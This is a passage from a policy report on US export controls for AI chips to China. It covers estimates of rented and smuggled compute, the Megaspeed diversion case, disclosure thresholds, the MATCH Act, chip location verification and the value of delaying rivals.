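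Chinese companies seem to rent chips mostly outside the United States, where the data centre's operator holds the records and the host government can demand them. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Tan thinks they probably prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. A Malaysian operator that wants more Nvidia chips still has a reason to answer questions from BIS, unlike the operator of a Beijing data centre running smuggled chips.

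### Traces of chips inside China

When smugglers take a chip to China, the seller's records list the wrong user, and the US government can't get the real user's records. Some purchases still appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. It also identified 50 diverted shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Prosecutors and journalists have described single operations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so these findings cover very little of the trade.

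Trade statistics can show signs of chip diversion, but they are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggled chips could explain the $3.2 billion difference, but part of it could also come from bookkeeping, because customs offices often record imports by country of origin and exports by the next destination.

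Governments can learn about Chinese-made chips from the sales figures that several of Huawei's competitors publish in company reports or stock-market prospectuses, and from analysts who take finished chips apart to see who made the components. Developers also publish details about their models. Meituan disclosed the size of LongCat-2.0 and the amount of data it used, so anyone can calculate that training took about 10^25 operations, even though the company didn't name its chips. But a developer that wants secrecy can withhold these details, and by the time a foreign government reads about a model, its training is over.

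### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Estimates of rented computing power vary widely because cloud companies don't publish the figure. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents.

For the upper figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the capacity that leading American AI labs use leaves 11 million. King then sorts out Nvidia's smaller customers, which brings the total to about 9 million. This total includes every chip a Chinese company could in principle rent, and nobody thinks Chinese companies rent them all. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true number is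 probably close to it.

ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It started with clusters that Chinese companies reportedly use, gave each a range of possible sizes and added a multiplier for undiscovered deals. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks random values from the ranges and adds them up. The largest uncertainty is the size of one cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance. ChinaTalk also knows little about how much Chinese companies rent from "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in AI chips.

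Chinese companies can probably use these chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts it because data takes time to travel between China and the data centre. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, so the distance to the customer matters little. Alibaba's and ByteDance's use of data centres in Southeast Asia also suggests that such training is possible.

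### How many chips smugglers bring in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on the market for them in China.

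For the first method, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations alleging that, in total, about 280,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of these. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies any diversion.

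Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its central guess is about 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its lower bound is 10 percent, and it gives both 60 and 80 percent as upper bounds. This guess affects the estimate more than any of the evidence does. For example, if investigators have found 150,000 H100-equivalents that did reach China, the total smuggled would be 600,000 at a 25 percent detection rate, 1.5 million at 10 percent, and less than 190,000 at 80 percent.

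The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the result to allow for buyers who arrange their own imports. The total was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

The two results are reasonably close. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from both, which it acknowledges narrows the final range. This works well only if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but both methods rely on much the same journalists and court cases, so the final range looks more certain than it is.

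Other estimates are lower but within Epoch AI's range. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement among these estimates is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case came out.

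ChinaTalk also compared smuggled chips with China's other sources of computing power. The last column shows the top of each range divided by the bottom, a rough measure of how well outsiders can count the chips.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
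| Rented | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7.0 |

Outsiders can apparently count Chinese-made chips better than rented American ones, because Chinese designers report sales while cloud companies keep their customers private. This is true even though the US government has far more power over the cloud companies. The estimated ranges are partly guesswork, so small differences between them mean little.

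The four sources add up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Both estimates are very uncertain, so the match may be luck.

Counting rented and smuggled chips greatly raises estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points by Epoch AI's central estimate, and rented chips would add about 5 more by ChinaTalk's estimate.

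### Megaspeed's missing chips

Investigators have had unusually good records in the Megaspeed case but still haven't said publicly where all the company's chips are. Megaspeed started in 2023 and runs data centres in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia had catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 processors.

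That leaves about 50,000 processors unaccounted for. Most seem to be Blackwell chips, so Epoch AI treats them as equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. The gap doesn't prove that anyone sent them to China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre when Nvidia made its count, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have been diverted.

The American investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, and that American and Singaporean officials carried out an inspection and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, the same month.

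Megaspeed says it has complied with export rules. In a December 2025 statement, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also said that the diversion claims were "debunked" in 2025, but it is not a disinterested witness because it profited from the sales.

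The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports, and Singapore is investigating suspected corporate fraud. In late November, BIS put seven companies on the Entity List, including several Megaspeed businesses and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. But BIS didn't state in the listing that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

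Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The count is still under way two years into the investigation, even with the seller's records and access to the company's premises. A foreign government trying to trace the same chips inside China would have neither the records nor the access.

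### How large a training run has to be before outsiders notice

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If an H100 averages 40 percent of its peak of 990 trillion operations per second, it performs 396 trillion, and the developer needs

10^26 / (8.64 × 10^6 × 3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 29,200 H100s

The same run would take about 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. ChinaTalk's figures imply that a 910C has a peak speed of about 760 trillion operations per second, or 0.77 times that of an H100. At 30 percent of peak speed, which allows for Huawei's weaker software and networking, the developer needs about 51,000 chips, or 48,000 if the peak is 800 trillion. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which gives about 49,000 chips.

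The next table applies the H100 calculation to smaller runs. The power figures assume 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip system and exclude cooling.

| Operations in 100 days | Example | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Threshold in the revoked American reporting rule | 29,200 | 37 MW |
| 2.4 × 10^25 | Estimate for Kimi K3 | 7,000 | 9 MW |
| 10^25 | Estimate for LongCat-2.0 | 2,900 | 4 MW |
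| 2.6 × 10^24 | The most a data centre at the November 2026 threshold could do | 760 | 1 MW |

A 37-megawatt data centre is hard to hide. Analysts can use satellite images of its cooling units, transformers and backup generators to estimate how much power the site can draw, which sets an upper limit on the number of chips inside. An Ascend cluster able to do the same work would probably be easier to spot, because it needs more chips and therefore more power and cooling.

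The images still don't show what the site is used for. It could be training one model, serving a chatbot to millions of people or holding chips for dozens of unrelated customers. Even someone who knew exactly which chips were inside would need the operator's records or a source in the company to learn that one customer had used most of them for three months.

A strong model may not need a site that large. By the estimate in the table, a developer could train Kimi K3 in 100 days with 9 megawatts, which is not unusual for a commercial data centre. Spreading 10^26 operations over 300 days would reduce the requirement to fewer than 10,000 H100s and about 12 megawatts. Newer chips also reduce the number needed, as about 13,000 B200s can do the work of 29,200 H100s. Satellite images can therefore help governments find sites where the largest runs could happen, but they will miss many runs that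 produce capable models, and the size of site worth watching will keep shrinking.

### Laws that depend on training thresholds

Some disclosure laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. Under both laws, the developer calculates its own total. A regulator that doubted an American company's figure could compare it with the company's cloud bills.

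For a Chinese model, the regulator would mostly have to rely on what the developer had published. The estimate for LongCat-2.0 is almost exactly 10^25 operations, so a small error in the number of active parameters or training tokens could put it on the wrong side of the European threshold. The estimate also leaves out any later training. Kimi K3 probably exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one, though its total is an outside estimate. If a developer released a model without saying how much data it had used, the regulator would have little to calculate from. If the developer never offered the model in Europe, it would have no duty to notify the Commission.

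BIS's November 2026 rule avoids part of this problem by measuring hardware. Its threshold, about 760 H100s, depends on how much computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies, not on how much is used to train a particular model, although the rule exempts commercial recommender systems. An operator can calculate the total before the customer starts. A frontier run needs about 38 times as many chips, so BIS should hear about a customer long before it could attempt one. But BIS will also hear about many customers whose work is of no concern.

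The older AI Diffusion Rule, which worked on a much larger scale, would have limited most countries to 790 million units of total processing performance between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converts this to about 50,000 H100s. That is enough for the 10^26 run with 20,000 chips to spare, and a country could have rented all 50,000 to one Chinese developer without exceeding its limit.

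### What licence applications could reveal

The November rule could give the US government its first systematic count of rented chips. Data centres already above the threshold will need licences to keep serving their Chinese customers. All the large deals journalists have reported would be well above it. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are about 45 times the threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times the threshold if they are B200s.

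To apply, an operator will presumably have to identify its Chinese customers and say how much computing power they use. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. In the five countries with a high risk of diversion, BIS will receive either a licence application or a report from the supplier for most shipments of advanced chips. Together these documents could replace much of the guesswork in King's and ChinaTalk's estimates.

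Licence applications would give BIS limited information about training, because they describe only what a customer plans to do. To find out whether the customer followed that plan, BIS would need regular usage reports. It can require them as a condition of a licence, but it would need staff to read them. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found BIS already stretched by its work on hardware exports.

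The exemption for commercial recommender systems leaves another gap. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, so part of its rented computing power may never appear in an application. It would be up to an operator to notice if the company later used the same chips to train a language model.

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because selling a chip to an American company at home is not an export. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centres could encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States instead. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS restrict both, was still going through Congress in July. A move to American data centres would let the US government see more, since its agencies have the most legal power there. Chinese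 companies know this, so few are likely to move willingly.

If BIS refused most licences, Chinese companies would have trouble finding other chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire output for 2026 at about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than the 1.03 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent. Other customers already want all of Huawei's chips. Some work would probably move to smuggled chips, which are the hardest to count.

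Data centres in Southeast Asia might also change suppliers. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the new rule threatens projects that depend on Chinese demand. Stan (2026) reports in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that in September, two months before the rule, Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project. The rule gives private operators a similar reason to consider Huawei.

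Tan expects the shortage of Chinese chips to limit such moves in the near term. If they happen, BIS would lose its sales records for the data centres involved and most of its influence over their operators. BIS has also warned that using Ascend chips may break American law, so operators have a reason not to advertise that they have them.

### What anyone knew before the controls

There is little public evidence that anyone could monitor Chinese AI before the chip controls, although the argument that controls make it harder to monitor assumes so. Until October 2022 a Chinese company could buy Nvidia's A100 without a licence, so BIS had no application stating who would use it or why. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s, but considers this one of its least certain figures for legal purchases because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide. Nvidia and the server makers must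 have known their largest customers, and their engineers probably learned something about those customers' work. Nobody has shown that they knew which models the customers were training, or that they told the US government.

Export controls produced new records. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, which made Chinese purchases much easier to count. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into Malaysia, and that Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules. American prosecutors have described in court how thousands of servers changed hands. Without the controls, Megaspeed could have sent its chips anywhere, and the US government would have had little reason to ask where they were.

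Controls also gave buyers reasons to avoid leaving records. A company that would once have bought H100s openly may now get them through a smuggler, which moves the chips from the best-counted category in ChinaTalk's table to the worst. The company also has a reason not to name its hardware in published papers, where outsiders used to find that information.

With rented chips, however, the controls may have made Chinese training easier for the American government to see. They encouraged Chinese developers to rent chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan, from data centre operators that depend on American suppliers, instead of buying chips for data centres at home. American agencies had more ways to find out about a ByteDance cluster in Johor than about one in Beijing, but it isn't publicly known how much they used them.

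So far, the controls have probably done little to reduce what governments know about how Chinese companies use their chips, because governments knew little to begin with. The number of chips in China has become harder to estimate, mostly because of smuggling. Governments could lose more information if Chinese developers move their training from rented chips to Chinese-made chips at home. Outsiders can now count Chinese-made chips fairly well, partly because Huawei still depends on foreign memory and Taiwanese dies that analysts can trace. Tracing will work less well as Chinese factories make more of the components themselves.

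## What would make controls on computing power last longer?

American controls on computing power work only while buyers lack a good alternative. To prolong that period, some people favour a short list of controls that allies support, while others want rules that reach further. Chip sellers want to keep supplying China so that it has less reason to replace them. The US government could also promise to limit future controls, or rely on oversight that would still work if China made all its own chips.

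### Narrow rules agreed with allies

If the governments of all the important suppliers ban the same sale, the buyer has no other source, and toolmakers have no reason to remove American parts.

The longest trial of this approach was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States, Japan and most NATO countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members had no treaty but met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of technology to withhold, such as computers, telecoms systems and metalworking machines.

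COCOM probably slowed the Soviet Union without stopping it, according to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of COCOM with the chip controls. The official who ran the Defense Department's export controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, though he was judging his own programme. The department later calculated that Soviet purchases and spying had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy did more than the controls to preserve the lead, because factory managers had to meet quotas and gained little by adopting new technology.

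COCOM worked best in the 1960s, when its members agreed on a narrow list of restricted exports. In the 1970s they requested thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, and those machines probably improved Soviet missile guidance. Later, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by selling equipment that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had refused such sales until it learned that French firms were selling similar machines.

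The worst dispute came when the United States went beyond what its allies had agreed to. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and the administration withdrew the sanctions within months, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* recounts.

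Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and the analyst Emily Weinstein have proposed a successor to COCOM that they call "COCOM's daughter". Lind and Mastanduno also want a short list of controlled products, but they think a formal body would force countries to choose between the United States and China. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 percent of COCOM members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate. A short list also lets companies design products that fall just outside it, as Nvidia did with the A800.

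An agreement limited to chipmaking tools would be easier to maintain than COCOM. Five companies in three countries make most of the tools. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that the tools are heavy, sell in small numbers and are hard to install and maintain. Chips, by contrast, are small enough to hide in other goods.

Lind and Mastanduno also overstate how well China has adapted. They describe Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 phone as containing no American technology, but SMIC made its processor with foreign machines, including American ones. They also cite the fall in America's share of the satellite market as evidence of design-out, although the telecoms crash explains part of the fall.

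### Wider rules and the MATCH Act

Dutch and Japanese engineers can still maintain machines in advanced Chinese plants where American engineers can't. A bipartisan bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would end that difference.

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), as introduced in the House in April, would give allied countries 150 days to match American controls. BIS and the State Department could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. After that, they would have to impose American controls on exports from any country that had not complied. They could do so by claiming jurisdiction over its machines or by restricting the American components that its toolmakers need.

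The bill would cover tools and components that, on the day it becomes law, China cannot make both in large volumes and to the standard of the world's leading supplier. It would cover immersion lithography machines whether or not China can make them. It would also ban servicing, from repairs to software updates, at advanced Chinese plants and at any site belonging to companies such as SMIC, YMTC and Huawei. Foreign-owned plants already operating in China would be exempt.

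Chinese toolmakers are among the restricted buyers. Restricting them could matter as much as the ban on machines, because Aishengna's new lithography machine still uses critical Japanese parts. A ban on finished machines gives Aishengna customers, but also banning components makes it harder for the company to supply them.

ChinaTalk doubts that China's advanced tools would stop working within a year without outside servicing, as some experts told it they would. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are mostly Chinese, and the plants could hire them directly. Spare parts would be harder to find, but unauthorised suppliers already sell many of them. Lithography is the exception, and ChinaTalk thinks losing ASML's machines could halt advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years.

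On 8 December 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's view that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. By the next day, the act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). This makes a delay less likely, but the act is not yet law.

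Supporters of the MATCH Act say it would close gaps that allied companies exploit. The group FDD Action, in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), emphasises the difference between American and allied rules. House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these chipmaking tools China probably could not make its own chips "for years to come".

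The Dutch government objects most strongly. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that he would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The bill could also encourage ASML to remove American technology from its machines, which it has had little reason to do so far. If the Netherlands copied the American rules, a redesign would be pointless because Dutch law would still block the sales to China. If the Netherlands refused, ASML could win back its Chinese customers only by escaping American jurisdiction. How much the bill encourages such redesigns therefore depends heavily on whether allies comply.

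ChinaTalk replies that years of negotiation have achieved little, and that a dispute over chip tools is minor compared with American threats to annex Greenland. Redesigning the machines would also be extremely difficult, because the bill, like the 2024 rules, covers foreign machines on the basis of the chips inside them. ChinaTalk calls the controls almost immutable, but the April bill would expire after five years.

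### Selling chips to keep buyers dependent

Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, have long argued for looser controls. They say that if Chinese developers can buy good American chips, they will keep writing software for CUDA, and Huawei will lose customers who would have helped it find faults in its products. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made a version of this argument in July 2025 when he defended sales of the H20. Reason (2025), an American libertarian magazine, blamed the controls for pushing China towards self-sufficiency, although China was already planning for it before the controls began.

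This strategy gives China more computing power now in exchange for a dependence that may not last. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so 440,000 of them would add half the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 output. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so these chips would mostly add to China's total instead of replacing Huawei's.

The Chinese government has also shown that it can stop purchases of American chips. Supporters can reply that developers still prefer Nvidia's chips, as their rentals abroad show, and that switching to different software is hard. Renting probably preserves dependence better than selling, because a data centre in Malaysia can disconnect a customer but Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold.

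Congress is moving in the opposite direction. The AI Overwatch Act, which is also included in the House's defence bill, would for at least 18 months block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop a similar measure. According to The Business Times, lawmakers have since become more willing to act because of questions about whether Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, knew of chips being diverted to China.

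### Promising to limit future controls

Foreign firms replace American technology partly because they fear future restrictions. A believable promise of restraint, like the one in Clayton and colleagues' model of economic coercion, would reduce that fear, at least among allies.

American governments find such promises hard to keep. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months, and BIS most recently extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule by only two months. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to invite public comment before changing a rule, and the MATCH Act would keep that exemption. Even if Congress passed a law limiting future controls, a later Congress could repeal it.

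Compensation could make a promise more believable. In the earlier example, a toolmaker expected to lose $120 million from a ban and could replace its American component for $100 million. If the US government agreed to pay a quarter of any profit lost to a future ban, the toolmaker's expected loss would fall to $90 million, and replacing the component would no longer be worthwhile. Officials would also think harder before imposing a ban if the government had to compensate firms for it. But the government would have to pay even when a ban was urgent and justified, and firms would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

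A more modest promise would be to exempt any ally that adopts equivalent controls. BIS did this for Japan and the Netherlands in 2024, and the MATCH Act would let it lift controls on countries that comply. This would give allied firms more certainty, but the United States would still set the terms.

### China's rule on rare earths

In October 2025 China announced a rule much like the American ones. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), it was the first in which China claimed control over products made abroad with its rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and other products. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. The rule covered certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, compared with the usual American de minimis threshold of 25 percent. China also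 planned to review uses in advanced chips case by case.

President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. After he met President Xi in South Korea, China paused the new measures for a year. Most of the provisions on foreign-made goods had not yet taken effect. China has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on the same day. China did not suspend the licensing system it introduced in April 2025, which covers seven other rare earths.

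Other governments responded to China's mineral controls much as China had responded to American chip controls. Within weeks of the October announcement, the United States signed minerals agreements with Australia and Japan, the European Commission announced a plan to develop other sources, and the G7 countries started an alliance to finance mines and refineries. The US government had already guaranteed a minimum price to MP Materials, an American producer, after the April controls.

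Earlier experience suggests that replacing Chinese rare earths will be slow. China restricted shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and the Japanese government then helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer. Japan's dependence on China fell from about 90 percent to 60 percent over the following decade. Most other countries kept buying from China because it was cheaper, and still depended on it in 2025.

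A similar pattern appears when China imposes the controls. Buyers look for alternatives, but they make large changes mainly when a government pays. The comparison has limits, because refining rare earths is an old process and Chinese suppliers can defeat new competitors by cutting prices, whereas the main obstacle to replacing ASML or TSMC is technical.

### Chip location checks

Safeguards built into chips could make controls easier to enforce without extending them to more products. The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, the third export-control bill in the House's defence package. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms, such as periodic location checks, before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion.

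The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server at a known place contacts the chip, which replies with an authenticated identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

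If a server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in Malaysia and gets an answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. GPS would be less useful, because its signals don't reach data centre interiors and are easy to fake.

A slow response proves much less than a fast one, since a congested network also causes delays. If a smuggler disconnects a chip, officials learn only that it has stopped responding. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device respond in its place. The check shows where a chip is, but not who is using it or what model they are training.

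In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judged this the best method when combined with physical inspections. It would generate leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but CSET thinks people have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. The paper recommends that one organisation track where every chip should be, even after resale, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. In the Megaspeed case, investigators could have used such a system to learn within days which of the roughly 50,000 missing processors had stopped responding.

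Chip companies have made conflicting public and private statements about whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since said some cloud companies outside the United States must use its software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

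These safeguards may give some buyers another reason to avoid American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, hidden ways for outsiders to get into or control the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence of either. China was already promoting domestic chips, so the complaint may have been partly a pretext, though American proposals alone were enough to provide one.

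Buyers have much more reason to fear a kill switch than a location check, because a kill switch would let the US government shut down their data centres during any later dispute, while a location check gives it information about them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, claims that the bill prohibits kill switches. But the passage it quotes states only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Foreign buyers might reasonably want a ban, and independent tests to confirm that the chips comply.

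An honest data centre operator in Malaysia would probably find it less trouble to answer a location ping than to apply for a licence. If location checks led BIS to approve sales faster, they could make American chips more attractive to buyers like this, but they would not help locate Huawei chips.

### Inspections and agreements between states

Oversight of Chinese-made chips would need China's consent. Under an agreement like the draft treaty on artificial superintelligence, inspectors could count any company's chips at factories and data centres and check how developers used the largest clusters.

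Rival countries have inspected each other's production before. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither country had supplied the other's missiles, so neither could have enforced the treaty by withholding parts.

But missiles were easier to recognise than forbidden training runs are. Inspectors would need usage records, which companies and armed forces would resist handing over. A government could also build an undeclared site too small to spot reliably in satellite images.

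Inspectors could reduce this problem by starting at the chip factories. Few plants make advanced chips, even in China, and records of how many wafers they process would limit how many chips a government could hide. SMIC's advanced plants would still be hard to conceal even if they used only Chinese machines. The main difficulty is political, because China has little reason to admit inspectors unless the United States accepts similar inspections or offers something else in return, such as chips.

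### How much a few years of delay is worth

CSIS calls export controls "at best a short-term palliative" and wants the United States to spend more on chip research. But a temporary control could serve its purpose if the next few years matter most for AI. How long a chip shortage delays developers depends on how quickly they increase the computing power they use.

Suppose the leading developers increase their training computation by a factor of g each year, and a rival has a fraction f of their computing power but grows at the same rate. The rival's delay, in years, is

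ln(1 / f) / ln(g)

The table assumes fourfold growth each year, roughly the trend of the early 2020s. The last column assumes that better algorithms also make each unit of computing power three times as useful every year for both sides, so g becomes 12.

| Rival's share of the leader's computing power | Delay from computing power alone | Delay with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | 3 months |
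| 10% | 20 months | 11 months |
| 4% | 28 months | 16 months |

The 4 percent row matches Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output relative to Nvidia's. The actual delay is probably shorter than that row shows, because Chinese companies also rent and smuggle Nvidia chips, and one developer with priority access could get far more than an average share. If controls also slow the growth of China's supply, the delay gets longer each year.

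Faster progress in AI shortens the delay that controls cause, but may make each month of delay more important. If the most dangerous systems are two years away, a servicing ban that disrupts Chinese plants now could be worthwhile even if it speeds up Chinese toolmaking later. If they are fifteen years away, the same ban might sacrifice American influence long before it is most useful, and narrow controls and good relations with allies would be safer.

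The benefit of the delay also depends on how companies and governments use it. Developers could do more safety research and testing, and governments could negotiate inspections, but American companies could also use their lead to build more powerful systems sooner. If the United States wants to trade chips for inspections, it has the most to offer while Chinese companies can't get enough chips at home. That offer will lose value as Huawei's output grows, and would be worth little once the controls had stopped working.
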